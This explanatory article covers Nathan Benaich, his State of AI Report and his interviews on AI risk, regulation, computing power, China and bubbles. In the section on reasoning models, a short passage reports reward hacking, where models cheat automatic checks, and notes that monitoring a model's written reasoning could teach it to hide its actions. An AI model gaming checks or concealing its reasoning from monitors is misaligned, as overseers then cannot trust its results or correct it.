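# Nathan Benaich's interviews and podcast appearances on AI progress and policy

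## Who Nathan Benaich is and why he is interviewed about AI

Nathan Benaich is a London venture capitalist whose firm, Air Street Capital, invests only in AI companies. Outside the investment business, he is best known for the State of AI Report, a free slide deck he has published every year since 2018. It covers AI research, industry, politics and safety, and ends with forecasts for the coming year, which he grades in the next edition. Journalists and podcast hosts ask him to explain each new edition. In these interviews, he has given opinions on how fast AI is advancing, how dangerous it is, how governments should regulate it and whether Europe can compete with the United States and China.

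### From cancer research to AI investing

Benaich studied biology at Williams College in Massachusetts and then took a doctorate at Cambridge. In the biography accompanying the Hidden Forces podcast episode *Investing on the Front Lines of the AI Arms Race*, he describes using laboratory work and computation to study how medicine might stop cancer from spreading through the body. In *State of AI Report 2026*, Benaich (2026) traces his interest in AI to those years.

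Benaich began investing in AI companies in 2013, when deep learning had barely left the research labs, as he recalled in a letter on Air Street Press, his firm's publication. He worked for two other venture firms, Playfair in London and Point Nine Capital in Berlin, and founded Air Street in 2019. Kahn (2020), Fortune's AI editor, reported in *Twitter and a Supercell billionaire are backing a new A.I.-focused venture capital* that Air Street had closed a first fund of $17 million. The investors included Twitter, which used money from its own balance sheet, and Jeff Dean, a senior vice president at Google. By March 2024 Benaich had a new fund of $121 million, according to Raging Capital Ventures (2024), and in March 2026 he closed a third, of $232 million.

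He runs all of this as a "solo general partner", meaning he alone decides what to buy. The Next Web's *Air Street Capital’s $232m fund is now Europe’s biggest solo GP raise* (2026) notes the drawback of having no committee to catch a blind spot.

He argued to investors in 2020 that ordinary venture firms could not judge very young AI companies because they did not understand the technology. "Generalism for technical fields like machine learning is dead," he told Kahn. His annual AI report is valuable to his firm, Air Street Capital, because it publicly displays the specialist knowledge the firm sells. The firm's website describes the report under the heading "Proof of authority" and says the research behind it guides the firm's investments.

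Benaich had also worked on policy before most of his interviews about it. Through Spinout.fyi, a project that collects data on the terms universities demand when their researchers start companies, he proposed reforms that the UK government accepted in 2023.

### How he makes the report

Benaich started the *State of AI Report* with Ian Hogarth, an engineer by training who co-founded the concert service Songkick and later invested in more than a hundred start-ups. Hogarth co-wrote the first five editions, then left to lead the British government's AI safety work. The report's website has listed Benaich as the sole author since 2023, but the 2024 edition (Benaich and Chalmers, 2024) also credits Alex Chalmers. It describes him as Air Street's platform lead and a former adviser to big technology companies on policy and positioning. That background is relevant to the edition's politics slides.

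Early editions of the *State of AI Report* had sections on research, talent, industry and politics. Hogarth and Benaich (2021) put AI safety under politics and counted fewer than 50 people working on it full time at the major labs. A year later the count was about 300, and *State of AI Report 2022* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2022) had a separate safety section. By 2024 the talent section was gone, leaving research, industry, politics and safety.

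Benaich and Chalmers choose what goes into the deck without a set formula. They call it a compilation of "the most interesting things we’ve seen", and Benaich says that choosing is much of the work. The operation is small. For the 2026 edition, he advertised for one research assistant to build charts, check facts and coordinate the outside review, with about 30 days' work between July and September at up to $3,000.

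Those outside reviewers are a real but limited safeguard. The 2021 edition names fourteen, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and the 2024 edition names twelve. Benaich calls the process peer review, but it differs from a scientific journal's because no independent editor can refuse publication, and the slide thanking the reviewers lists their names but not any objections they raised.

The forecasts are the most unusual part of the *State of AI Report*. Each edition makes roughly ten, worded so that an outsider could check them within a year, and the next edition marks each as a hit, a partial or a miss, with a line of justification. The release dates below come from Benaich's *State of AI Report*, and the marks come from the report's page on its own accuracy.

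| Edition | Released | Named authors | Hits | Partials | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 29 June | Benaich, Hogarth | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 2019 | 28 June | Benaich, Hogarth | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2020 | 1 October | Benaich, Hogarth | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 2021 | 12 October | Benaich, Hogarth | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2022 | 11 October | Benaich, Hogarth | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 2023 | 12 October | Benaich | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 2024 | 10 October | Benaich, Chalmers | 5 | 2 | 3 |

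That makes 31 correct forecasts out of 59, or 53% (48% with the 2025 forecasts included). It is hard to say whether that is a good record. Benaich argues, correctly, that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of the forecasts concern unlikely events, such as a particular merger collapsing. But he doesn't give probabilities for them, so nobody can work out whether he is right as often as he expects to be.

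He also marks his own forecasts, which he admits on the accuracy page, where he advises readers to treat the partial hits "with appropriate suspicion". The full hits need the same suspicion. One forecast from 2023 was that a large AI company would buy or build a maker of chips for running trained models. The 2024 deck counts it as a hit because OpenAI's Sam Altman was reportedly raising money to do so, and Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were still developing their own chips. Another was that an AI-generated song would reach the Billboard top ten or Spotify's top hits of 2024. The evidence for that hit is a song from the year before and another that reached number 27 in Germany. Stricter marking would reduce the 2023 edition's hits from five to three. In a similar case in the 2021 deck, a forecast of the first dense model with ten trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model)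 counted as a hit because Microsoft had shown that it *could* train one that large.

Still, people can make this complaint only because the wording of the forecasts and the reasons for the marks are public. Some of the marks are also harsh. Benaich scored his forecast of a billion-dollar training run as a miss because it didn't happen within the year, although it came true soon afterward.

Benaich's forecasting record varies by subject, which matters more for the interviews than his overall score. Counting partially correct forecasts as half, he scored 75% on industry and 63% on research through the 2024 edition, but only 38% on geopolitics and 38% on investment, even though he is an investor. He scored 67% on both policy and safety, but made only six forecasts on policy and three on safety. The record supports listening to him on what AI companies will do next, but it is too thin to show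 much about how well he predicts what governments will do.

### Why October brings interviews

Every edition of the report since 2020 has come out in the first half of October. Editors know when to expect it, can read it for free, and find a ranking of the leading labs and a set of forecasts to debate in one slide deck. Kahn (2024) opened a Fortune newsletter with the report five days after its release and called it "magisterial". In 2025 Benaich appeared on a live technology show eight days after the release. Most of his public comments on AI policy come from the launch interviews he gives in these weeks.

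He also gives interviews when he has a new fund. The 2020 Fortune interview announced one. The Raging Capital Ventures interview of 27 March 2024 mentions another when introducing him, and goes on to discuss companies he partly owns. In March 2026 he was back on the same live show two days after The Next Web covered his third fund. It helps to check what prompted an interview, because in the fund interviews he is speaking as someone who has just raised money.

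The formats vary a lot in how much they preserve of what Benaich said. Kahn's 2020 article is a conventional news interview that quotes him directly. The State of AI Report's media list, in *About the State of AI*, includes seven Financial Times articles and two Bloomberg Opinion columns, but an article that cites the report is not necessarily an interview with Benaich. Television interviews on CNBC or Bloomberg appear to leave no readable record.

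Long podcasts give Benaich the most time to talk. In a Hidden Forces episode about the year of the "DeepSeek moment" (the arrival in early 2025 of a strong, cheap Chinese model), he and the host, Demetri Kofinas, discussed technical advances in the first hour and business and geopolitics in the second. Only subscribers can read the show's transcripts, so only a description of the topics is public. The November 2024 episode *State of AI 2024* also has only a public description. Zeta Alpha's *Nathan Benaich*, an interview that followed the October 2022 edition, has a full public transcript.

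The live show is TBPN, a technology and business programme. TBPN Digest's *Nathan Benaich on the State of AI* (2025) covers his appearance on 17 October 2025, and its *Air Street Capital closes $232M Fund III* (2026) covers his appearance on 25 March 2026. Both are machine-generated summaries that give the gist of his argument but are not reliable for his exact words. He also speaks at conferences. MIT Technology Review's *The State of AI* (2024) lists a 25-minute session with him on the morning of 22 May 2024, on the trends and forecasts in the report.

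### An investor talking about his own market

Benaich has a financial stake in the industry he talks about through Air Street's investments. Its holdings include Synthesia, which makes AI video, ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, and Wayve, which makes software for self-driving cars. It also holds stakes in Crusoe and Lambda, which supply computing power for AI, and Delian Alliance Industries, which builds autonomous defence systems.

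He praises these companies in public. In the Air Street Press letter announcing the third fund, he cited Synthesia's revenue of more than $150 million a year and the 500 cities in which Wayve's software can drive. Readers don't expect such a letter to be detached, but they take the report as analysis, so his investments matter more there. In the essay that launched the 2026 edition, Benaich argues that robotics is nearing its "GPT-2 moment", a reference to the 2019 language model that gave an early sign of what larger models would do. He cites systems from Skild, Wayve and Odyssey as evidence. To his credit, he discloses in the same passage that he has invested in two of the three, but readers still cannot tell which rival systems he considered and left out.

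The interest also extends to policy. TBPN Digest reports that he favours defence and security companies in Europe because geopolitical constraints shield them from foreign competitors. Delian gains if European governments buy more defence technology from European firms, and suppliers of computing power gain if those governments pay for more of it. According to The Next Web, Air Street joined Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, in a £2 billion commitment to British AI in 2025. The report covers Nvidia's dominance nearly every year.

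The report's website describes it as "independent" because no AI vendor or lab sponsors it. This is a narrow sense of the word, since a senior Google executive was an investor in Benaich's first fund while the report was assessing Google's research.

Dubach (2025) writes in *The State of AI Report 2025* that Benaich's report "obviously comes with a lot of bias" because he invests in AI companies. Dubach's example is that year's survey of AI practitioners, which is an odd choice. Polling people who already work with AI is a sampling problem that an author with no investments could have had too. Dubach also recommends the report's review of the year's research.

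The outside reviewers, the public marks and a declaration of interests are reasons to discount Benaich's claims less. The declaration is the weakest of these. Slide 208 of the 2024 deck discloses that the authors hold stakes in companies the report cites and refers readers to Air Street's portfolio page. It does not identify the affected slides, and podcast listeners do not see it.

Investing also gives Benaich information, because he sees how AI companies are doing before the public does. He has been investing since 2013, long enough that his belief in AI probably came before most of the money. That makes him sincere, but he still has a financial interest in the views he promotes. Air Street does better if people believe that AI is advancing fast, if regulation stays light, and if Europe spends on computing and defence. When he argues for any of those, he needs evidence from outside Air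 Street's portfolio. When he argues for caution or stricter oversight, he deserves more credit because he is speaking against his own interest.

### Terms that recur in the interviews

A **frontier model** is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. In the 2024 deck, the term covered GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have long since surpassed.

**Existential risk** is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. It is the most severe kind of risk in AI safety, which Benaich and Chalmers define as work on risks from "minor to catastrophic". People who disagree about existential risk may agree entirely about fraud or hacking, and an interviewer who asks about "safety" can mean either kind of risk.

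An **AI safety institute** is a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Britain founded the first in 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. Other governments followed Britain in setting up similar institutes.

The **EU AI Act** is the European Union's 2024 law on AI. It sorts systems by risk and bans a few uses. It sets strict requirements for others, such as software that screens job applicants, and leaves most alone. Developers of general-purpose models have separate obligations.

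**Sovereign AI** is a country's effort to have AI computing capacity or models that it controls itself. Hogarth and Benaich described the idea in 2021, before the phrase became popular, writing that language models had become "nationalised", with each country wanting its own. Because the definition requires only one of the two, it can include a government that pays for a data centre on its own soil but depends on a foreign company for every model that runs in it.

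## 2022 to 2024: AI risk, safety institutes and regulation

### The 2022 interviews

Benaich and Hogarth published their 2022 report in October, before ChatGPT was released and when few people outside the field talked about AI safety. Interviewers often spoke to them together, so it is easy to credit Benaich with Hogarth's opinions. The public description of Exponential View's podcast *The AI Revolution is Just Beginning (with Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth)* (2021) mentions their joint take on keeping AI "safe for humanity" without separating their views.

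In *Big tech has not monopolized big A.I. models* (Kahn, 2022), Benaich said that loose collectives of researchers were now producing large AI models too, despite the usual assumption in software that Google, Apple and Facebook would win because they had the most talent and computing power. "Progress is not centralized," he said. He saw chips as the exception. He thought Nvidia had locked in its customers with CUDA, the programming interface that developers use to run AI on its chips, while newer chip companies had neglected software.

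It was Hogarth who raised safety, telling Kahn that AI was becoming more capable faster than anyone was learning to make it safe. He said open-source models were easier to audit but also easier to use for fraud and misinformation. He saw "a moral hazard" in spending so much on building more powerful models and so little on safety. Hogarth had invested in Anthropic, a lab that presents itself as focused on safety, so he had a stake in the subject.

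Benaich spoke alone to Zeta Alpha a few weeks later, just after the launch of ChatGPT. He conceded that he and Hogarth "didn't per se predict" a model like it. He was struck by the return of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding the outputs people prefer. Researchers had once seen it as a path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks, but were now using it to make models behave as people wanted.

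He had also become less sure that progress would stay decentralised. He saw a credible path to an OpenAI "monopoly in model capabilities", because other companies might decide that building equally large models wasn't worth the cost. The view he had given Kahn proved more accurate. In its essay launching the 2024 report, Air Street Press (2024) said rival labs had largely caught up with OpenAI before it released o1, its first reasoning model. The essay also said that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download, could "hold its own" against the best models.

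One 2022 forecast was that an elected politician in the US, the UK or the EU would back a proposal to regulate AGI labs like biology labs that handle dangerous pathogens. Benaich told Zeta Alpha that biologists who experiment on viruses must follow safety protocols, work in particular facilities and log what they do, but nobody asks the same of people running experiments on a computer. He was predicting such regulation, not recommending it. When the interviewer suggested that politicians would regulate whole labs, Benaich called that "quite a blunt instrument", since only part of a lab's work might be dangerous.

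He was much keener on governments as customers. He wanted them to buy from struggling AI chip start-ups, as the US government had bought early integrated circuits in the 1960s, and to build national supercomputing centres. He repeated in later interviews that governments should pay for infrastructure and be slow to write rules.

### Existential risk and the Sifted interview

By 2023, prime ministers were discussing AI risk. Benaich wrote in that year's report that it had "shed its status as the unloved cousin" of AI research. On the day the report was published, he gave his fullest interview on AI risk to Tim Smith of Sifted, a news site covering European start-ups.

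In *‘France is a bit overhyped’* (Smith, 2023), Benaich said he worried less about existential risk than about misinformation or the effect on young people of companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. He gave two reasons for discounting existential risk. First, biologists say "you don't need AGI" to develop something like a new anthrax. Second, he saw a financial motive behind the warnings: "Being an AI doomer is like part of the fundraising strategy in a way." He described the pitch as a founder claiming to have invented something powerful enough to wreak havoc and to be the one who can save you from it.

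The anthrax point is true of experts, who could make dangerous pathogens long before language models existed. The worry about AI and biology is mostly that a model could let a novice do what used to take years of training. If that doesn't require AGI, the danger may be closer, because a much weaker model could be enough.

The evidence on novices is mixed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory, in which help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. This supports Benaich's remark, at least for models from mid-2025. But in *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic treated a much newer model as having reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, the one for weapons that already exist. A company's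 judgement of its own product is weaker evidence than a trial, but the trial tested models more than a year older. Benaich's remark was reasonable about the AI of 2023 but is a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

His fundraising argument has a different problem. It is about why people talk about the risk, and a founder can exaggerate a real danger to raise money. It is also a poor explanation for some of the warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about risk (Fortune, 2026). Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI a year later, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Neither man was obviously helping his employer raise money. If motives matter, Benaich's own financial interest is also relevant.

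The argument is stronger when he limits it to AI companies and the rules they ask for, as he did in a March 2024 interview with the investor William Martin (Martin, 2024, *Interview with Nathan Benaich, Air Street Capital*). He said there might be "legitimate safety concerns" but that commercial motives were also at work. He argued that a heavily regulated market of closed models would benefit a few rich incumbents and harm competition, innovation and safety research. He backed Meta for releasing its models openly.

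Hogarth had read the same research for five editions and reached a very different conclusion. In an April 2023 essay in the Financial Times, he called for a slowdown in the race to build "God-like AI". That June the British government put him in charge of its new AI taskforce. A sceptic could question his motives too, because he had invested in Anthropic, but he is unlikely to have taken a government job to raise venture capital.

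Benaich thought misinformation and companion apps were more pressing dangers, and he was partly right about misinformation. The outline of The Gradient's *2023 in AI, with Nathan Benaich* (2023), a December podcast, lists the misuse of AI in elections as a forecast already "coming true in Bangladesh". But *A Year of Contending Forces*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of his 2024 report, describes the widespread fears about that year's elections as unfounded. People were instead using ordinary AI tools to harass and impersonate private citizens, often with fake pornographic images. Benaich was early to worry about companion apps. Character.AI, one of the best-known companion services, later faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors, as Futurism (2026) noted in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

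Smith also asked whether France was the sleeping giant of European AI. Benaich said it was "probably a bit overhyped". He thought the French researchers were excellent but had been around for years, and that France was simply better than Britain at marketing its technology. His report counted 27 British AI companies worth at least a billion dollars, more than double the number in any other European country. Five months later he told Martin that Britain's lead looked "increasingly fragile" and that France might overtake it. Such a large, quick change suggests that neither answer was a firm forecast.

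He was more consistent about Google DeepMind, the company's London-based AI lab. He told Smith that its leaders cared more about solving scientific problems than about chasing OpenAI, and he admired them for it. He still expected Google to compete with OpenAI, because its advertising business could pay for the effort.

### What safety institutes can test

Hogarth's taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The UK government said it needed the institute mainly because companies' own safety research followed no common standard, and because only a government could test for some national security dangers, since the tests rely on very sensitive knowledge.

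Little of what Benaich said about the institutes in speech is on record. The Gradient's outline shows that he spent about five minutes on Britain's early access to frontier models, standard-setting and the difficulties of regulation. His position is clearer in *State of AI Report 2024* (Benaich, 2024), which distinguishes the ability to test models from access to them. An institute can hire researchers, build tools and form foreign partnerships, and still have no guarantee of getting access to a particular model in time.

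In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, pointed out that the UK AI Safety Institute could test a model only if its developer agreed, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. It also said that passing the tests wouldn't prove that a product is safe in use, even if the safety institute had access, because a developer can train a model on the test questions or choose the tests that make it look good.

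Access to models did improve. The think tank CEPA later reported that OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had agreed to share frontier models with the institute before deployment, and that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. Britain secured these agreements without a law, which helps Benaich's case for light regulation. But developers can still refuse access. The obvious way to guarantee it is to require it by law, and Benaich was arguing against large-scale AI legislation.

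His firm, Air Street, saw the weakness of voluntary arrangements in the United States. President Biden's 2023 executive order had turned the labs' non-binding safety promises into formal requirements, but Air Street warned in the 2024 launch essay that a president could revoke such an order "at the stroke of a pen". Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

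### The case against broad AI laws

In a signed statement for *State of European Tech* (2023), an annual survey of the continent's technology industry, Benaich wrote that governments could help most by providing infrastructure: cloud computing for start-ups, fairer terms for university spinouts, and simpler rules for setting up venture funds. He argued that "regulating AI isn’t like regulating Airbus" and that large-scale legislation would slow progress and strengthen "a small clique of US tech companies". He wanted Europe to treat AI like any other technology and judge its risks by how people use it.

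In mid-2024, his firm applied this thinking to SB 1047, a bill then before California's legislature that would have imposed safety duties and legal liability on the developers of the largest models. Air Street Press' *California's AI bill was an avoidable disaster* uses "we" throughout, so it is safest to read it as the firm's position and not as Benaich's own words.

Air Street's first objection was to the bill's definition of a large model. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and also any model that could be expected to perform as well as one trained on that scale in 2024. If a company used 10^26 calculations to train a model badly, a rival that matched its performance with far less computing power might also fall under the law. Air Street imagined a big company deliberately releasing a poor model to subject its competitors to the law.

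Air Street's second objection was about open-source AI. It said the bill would make developers responsible for what other people did with their models, and would require them to show that a model could not make it easier to cause $500 million of damage. Air Street considered this close to impossible, and argued that search engines and well-stocked libraries would struggle to meet the same standard. The library comparison is weak, because the bill was concerned with harms that would be significantly harder to cause without the model. The liability point is more serious, since a developer can't withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

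A California State Assembly committee disagreed with the bill's critics. Its analysis called the requirements "not onerous", partly because they affected only models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. That threshold largely resolves Air Street's first objection, because it would exclude a cheap model however well it performed. The second objection still stands for companies such as Meta, which could afford to train very large models and give them away.

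Air Street was almost as hard on the bill's opponents. They kept accusing big technology companies of "regulatory capture", or wanting rules that would hurt smaller rivals. Air Street thought this was sometimes true but too complicated to persuade a legislator, and in this case the big companies hadn't lobbied for the bill. Opponents also spent their time on X, where few legislators were listening. Air Street's first piece of advice to them was to "stop discussing the motivations of safety advocates" and answer the advocates' best arguments as if they were sincere.

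Benaich had done the opposite with Smith eight months earlier, but the firm hadn't really changed its mind. The same essay accuses some people of stoking panic to raise funds. Its recommendation to take safety advocates' arguments seriously "even if you don’t believe they are serious" was good advice about how to win.

The essay also weakens one of Benaich's own arguments. Opponents of SB 1047 often argued that governments should regulate harmful uses of AI and leave the technology alone, which is close to what Benaich had recommended for Europe. Air Street called this true "to an extent", but pointed out that governments already regulate radio frequencies, combustion engines and encryption standards as technologies. The opponents' argument helped defeat the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because it singled out models by size and cost without considering whether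 people were using them in high-risk settings.

California tried again the next year with SB 53. The new law requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. It does not include the earlier bill's liability for misuse. This outcome roughly matched what Air Street had told opponents, which was that they would never stop all safety regulation and should aim to soften the worst of it.

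Air Street had drawn the same lesson from the EU AI Act. The French AI company Mistral had lobbied hard and won changes to the rules on open-source models. In its 2024 launch essay, Air Street blamed European regulation for delayed and abandoned products, citing Anthropic's Claude, which did not reach the EU until May 2024. The report published alongside the essay predicted that the Act would have a softer start than people expected. Learn Prompting's *Key Takeaways from State of AI Report 2024 and 2025 Predictions* lists this among that year's ten predictions.

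The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but the law firm Taylor Wessing noted that none of its obligations applied at the end of that year. The first bans took effect on schedule in February 2025, and the duties on developers of general-purpose models followed in August. The strictest rules, for high-risk uses, were due in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying many of them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses like hiring. Lumenova AI (2025), which sells AI governance software, described the wider package as "a governance reality check, not necessarily a retreat". Benaich predicted the direction correctly, but the Commission's proposal, the clearest sign of softening, came about a month after his twelve-month forecast period ended.

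### From existential risk to making money

By the autumn of 2024 Benaich thought the argument about extinction had faded. On 14 November he appeared in *State of AI 2024*, an episode of the investor Matt Turck's MAD Podcast. According to its public description, the two discussed a shift in the industry's "vibes", from concern about existential risk the previous year to a race to make money. His firm had made a similar point in the launch essay, writing that existential risk had "taken a back seat" as companies tried to commercialise their models.

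This is hard to reconcile with what he had told Smith. If talk of doom helped companies to raise money, they had little reason to drop it when money mattered most. Both remarks could be true if the companies were now addressing a different audience. A frightening story may impress investors, who want to own something powerful, but put off a bank that is choosing software for its staff. Benaich doesn't seem to have made this argument himself.

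Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the same change of mood from the other side of the debate. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that worry about AI risk peaked in 2023 and 2024, and that by 2025 and 2026 the opportunities of AI were driving many political decisions. He partly blames sensational voices on social media for the backlash, but calls the swing "unfortunate" because the dangers of a technology don't depend on how people feel about it.

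In January 2025, Air Street Press' *Vibe shifts* described the safety debate as "much cooler", even though the latest report had its longest ever section on safety research. Air Street concluded that political and economic reality tends to win out over loud arguments on social media. That conclusion did not hold for long. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon's warning about AI drew more than 100 million views within days, Fortune reported, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's resignation post in 2024. Fortune attributed the difference to a change in politics, since Coxon's argument was not obviously new.

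## October 2025 to January 2026: reasoning models, computing power and Europe's spending

Benaich released his 2025 report on 9 October, and the interviews that followed were mostly about money, computing power and competition between countries, with even less attention to safety than before. His launch essay, Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025), said the network of AI safety institutes had "collapsed" after Washington stopped attending its meetings. It also put the 2025 spending of the 11 major US safety organisations at $133 million, less than the frontier labs "burn in a day". Neither Benaich nor his hosts raised safety when he appeared on TBPN eight days after the report's release.

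Benaich's TBPN interview, on 17 October, lasted about a quarter of an hour. He then appeared on Matt Turck's MAD Podcast on 30 October, Hidden Forces (episode 448) on 10 November, and The Peel, a podcast hosted by Turner Novak, on 22 January 2026. TBPN publishes a full transcript, but its names and numbers need checking. Software seems to have produced it, since it turns Air Street into "Airstream". The Peel sends its transcripts out by newsletter, but its public outline lists about nine minutes on sovereign AI and more than twenty on whether AI was in a bubble.

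### Why reasoning models improved unevenly

A reasoning model works through a problem in steps before it answers, and along the way it can check its work and try alternatives. *State of AI Report 2025* (Benaich, 2025) attributes much of that year's progress to this process.

Labs train such models partly by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a maths problem with a known answer, or writes a program that has to pass a set of tests. Software checks the result, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever led to a correct answer or a working program. Nobody has to read the attempts, so a lab can run the process very many times. The method is much harder to apply to legal opinions or short stories, because people disagree about what makes a good one. The launch essay's examples of success are all from mathematics: gold-medal scores at the maths Olympiad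 for OpenAI and Google models, and formal proofs from models that anyone can download.

According to its public description, the Hidden Forces episode also discussed why models seemed to be getting worse in some areas while improving at coding and scientific research. The description does not name the areas or give Benaich's explanation. Advice is hard to check, which explains why a model might improve slowly at giving it, but not why the model would get worse. To explain a decline, training on checkable tasks would have to damage something the model could already do, which is possible but needs its own evidence. Users' impressions are not enough to settle the question. Benaich wrote in 2026 that he found Anthropic's Opus 4.6 good, Opus 5 "a step back" and Opus 5.5 good again, but this is one person's experience of three models.

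AI kept improving in fields where answers can be checked. By the 2026 report, it had solved nine problems in a collection of open mathematical problems kept by the research group Epoch AI, four of them without human help.

Models can also cheat automatic checks, which researchers call reward hacking. In a study that Benaich cites, reading a model's written reasoning helped to catch the cheating. But training the model to look good to a monitor that reads its reasoning could encourage it to hide what it was doing, making the monitor less useful.

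On TBPN, Benaich focused more on what better models meant for start-ups. He said they used to spend their first few million dollars building an AI system, only to find that the customer had other priorities. Now they could start with a model that already worked and spend the money finding out what people would buy.

### China's open-weight models

Air Street Press wrote that OpenAI still led in October 2025, but that the Chinese models DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi were within a few points of it on reasoning and coding. The essay called China "a credible and popular #2".

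The evidence that Chinese open models were popular was strong. Alibaba's Qwen was the basis for 40% of new fine-tunes (models adapted for particular purposes) on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Science|Business' *State of AI 2025* (2025) quotes the report's statement that China's lead in open models "isn't because the West gave up". Chinese models had become smarter and came in more sizes, including ones small enough for developers to run on their own machines. France's Mistral had been popular in 2024 but had since fallen well behind.

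Downloads and fine-tunes only measure competition among models that people can download. The best American models were mostly closed, so Qwen was competing with Meta's Llama and Mistral for these users, and could beat both without matching OpenAI's models.

Benaich forecast that a Chinese lab would overtake the Americans on a major leaderboard within a year, and gave LMArena and Artificial Analysis as examples. He later counted this as correct because a Chinese lab had topped "a major task leaderboard". But when the 2026 report came out, Google led LMArena and Anthropic led Artificial Analysis, and he described the frontier as a race between those two companies and OpenAI. China was still second, as he had said in 2025.

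### Measuring the growth in computing power

When TBPN's hosts asked Benaich which single number he liked to focus on, he picked his Compute Index, which his firm started with Zeta Alpha in 2022. He had searched the internet for every AI computing cluster with a documented size, and found "probably like a 100 x increase" in three years.

That figure is good enough to show very rapid growth, but not its exact size. State of AI Report's *Compute Index Sources* (2026) explains that the counts for national supercomputers are exact, while those for large companies are best estimates or announced commitments. Some of the growth may therefore come from companies disclosing more of what they own, and some from chips that aren't yet in use. For Nvidia's newest chips, the 2026 index separates those in use from those that companies are installing or have only announced. Benaich also didn't say whether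 he meant a hundred times as many chips or a hundred times the computing power, which are different because newer chips do more work.

He also said that "90% of AI research papers rely on an NVIDIA chipset". The figure comes from searching openly available papers for the names of chips. Air Street Press' *91% of AI papers used NVIDIA in 2024* gives the last full-year result before the interview. Air Street Press' *State of AI Compute Index v4 (June 2025)* (2025) puts the number of papers for 2024 at nearly 49,000. The count leaves out papers that don't mention their hardware, so his claim about all AI research papers was too broad. Each paper also counts equally, whether the research used one graphics card or ten thousand.

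The figure is therefore a better guide to what researchers use in published work than to what the leading labs are buying, for which it is a poor guide. State of AI Report's *Compute Index* (2026) lists the computing deals that OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed in gigawatts, a measure of electrical power. They total about 42 gigawatts, with Nvidia accounting for about 11, or 27%. Most of these figures are upper limits on what the labs may eventually use, so Nvidia's share of what they actually run could be very different. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) concludes that Nvidia's challengers are "moving, but still not displacing it". That conclusion fits the research papers better than it fits the labs' future orders.

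Benaich had expected part of this. He told TBPN that OpenAI's deal with AMD gave it rights to AMD shares, and therefore a reason to make AMD's chips work. He thought Anthropic was doing something similar for Amazon's chips, as a kind of "IT help desk".

### Electricity as the next limit

Benaich's report projected that electricity could replace chips as the main limit on AI by 2030. Science|Business quotes it as saying that, if current trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer would by then cost $200 billion, contain two million chips and need as much power as nine nuclear reactors produce. That would make the grid "rather than chips or capital the likely binding constraint".

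The launch essay made the problem sound more immediate. China had added more than 400 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024 and the US only 41. Those totals cover each country's whole economy, and the report also found that the US had nine times China's AI computing capacity. China was better placed to supply power to new data centres but had far fewer chips to run in them.

By late 2026, some evidence supported his view. According to Benaich, CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, had 1.5 gigawatts running at the end of June and had contracts for 4.2 gigawatts by August. A shortage of electricity could explain the gap, but so could a shortage of chips or the time it takes to build.

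The evidence of local opposition is clearer. In a Gallup survey that March, 71% of Americans opposed having an AI data centre in their area, compared with 53% for a nuclear plant. In the second quarter, opponents blocked or delayed at least 45 projects worth nearly $68 billion in planned investment. Benaich had forecast that this backlash would spread across the US and sway some of the 2026 elections. He rated the forecast partly correct, since the backlash had arrived but its effect on the November vote was still unknown.

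### Whether AI was in a bubble

Benaich told TBPN there were "probably local bubbles" all the time. He thought one could be forming in data-centre spending and in the deals that tied AI companies to each other. He was also wary of Wall Street's excitement.

*12 October 2025* (Evans, 2025) describes the deals that had prompted talk of a bubble that week. Nvidia had a $100 billion arrangement with OpenAI that amounted to vendor finance, in which a seller helps its customer pay. OpenAI would also buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips from AMD, and in exchange could receive up to 10% of AMD's shares. A chip maker that finances its customer risks losing both the sales and the investment if demand for AI disappoints.

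Benaich argued in defence that the results of any bubble would still be "really, really productive". This is probably true, but it doesn't help the investors. Many who paid for the internet during the 1990s boom lost their money in the crash, even though people kept using it. Benaich had been harsher in the report, which Science|Business quotes as accusing the industry of "financial sleight of hand" that concealed "mountains of debt".

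As evidence of real demand, Benaich mentioned the growth of ElevenLabs and Synthesia, both of which he has invested in, and spending data from Ramp, a company-card business that sponsors TBPN. Air Street Press had used the Ramp data to say that 44% of US businesses paid for AI, up from 5% in 2023. The figure describes Ramp's customers, who may well buy new software sooner than other firms.

Better evidence of demand came in 2026, when Benaich reported that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had risen from about $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion by late summer. He had been right that customers wanted the products, but it is still unclear whether they will ever pay enough to cover the cost of the data centres.

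### The survey of AI practitioners

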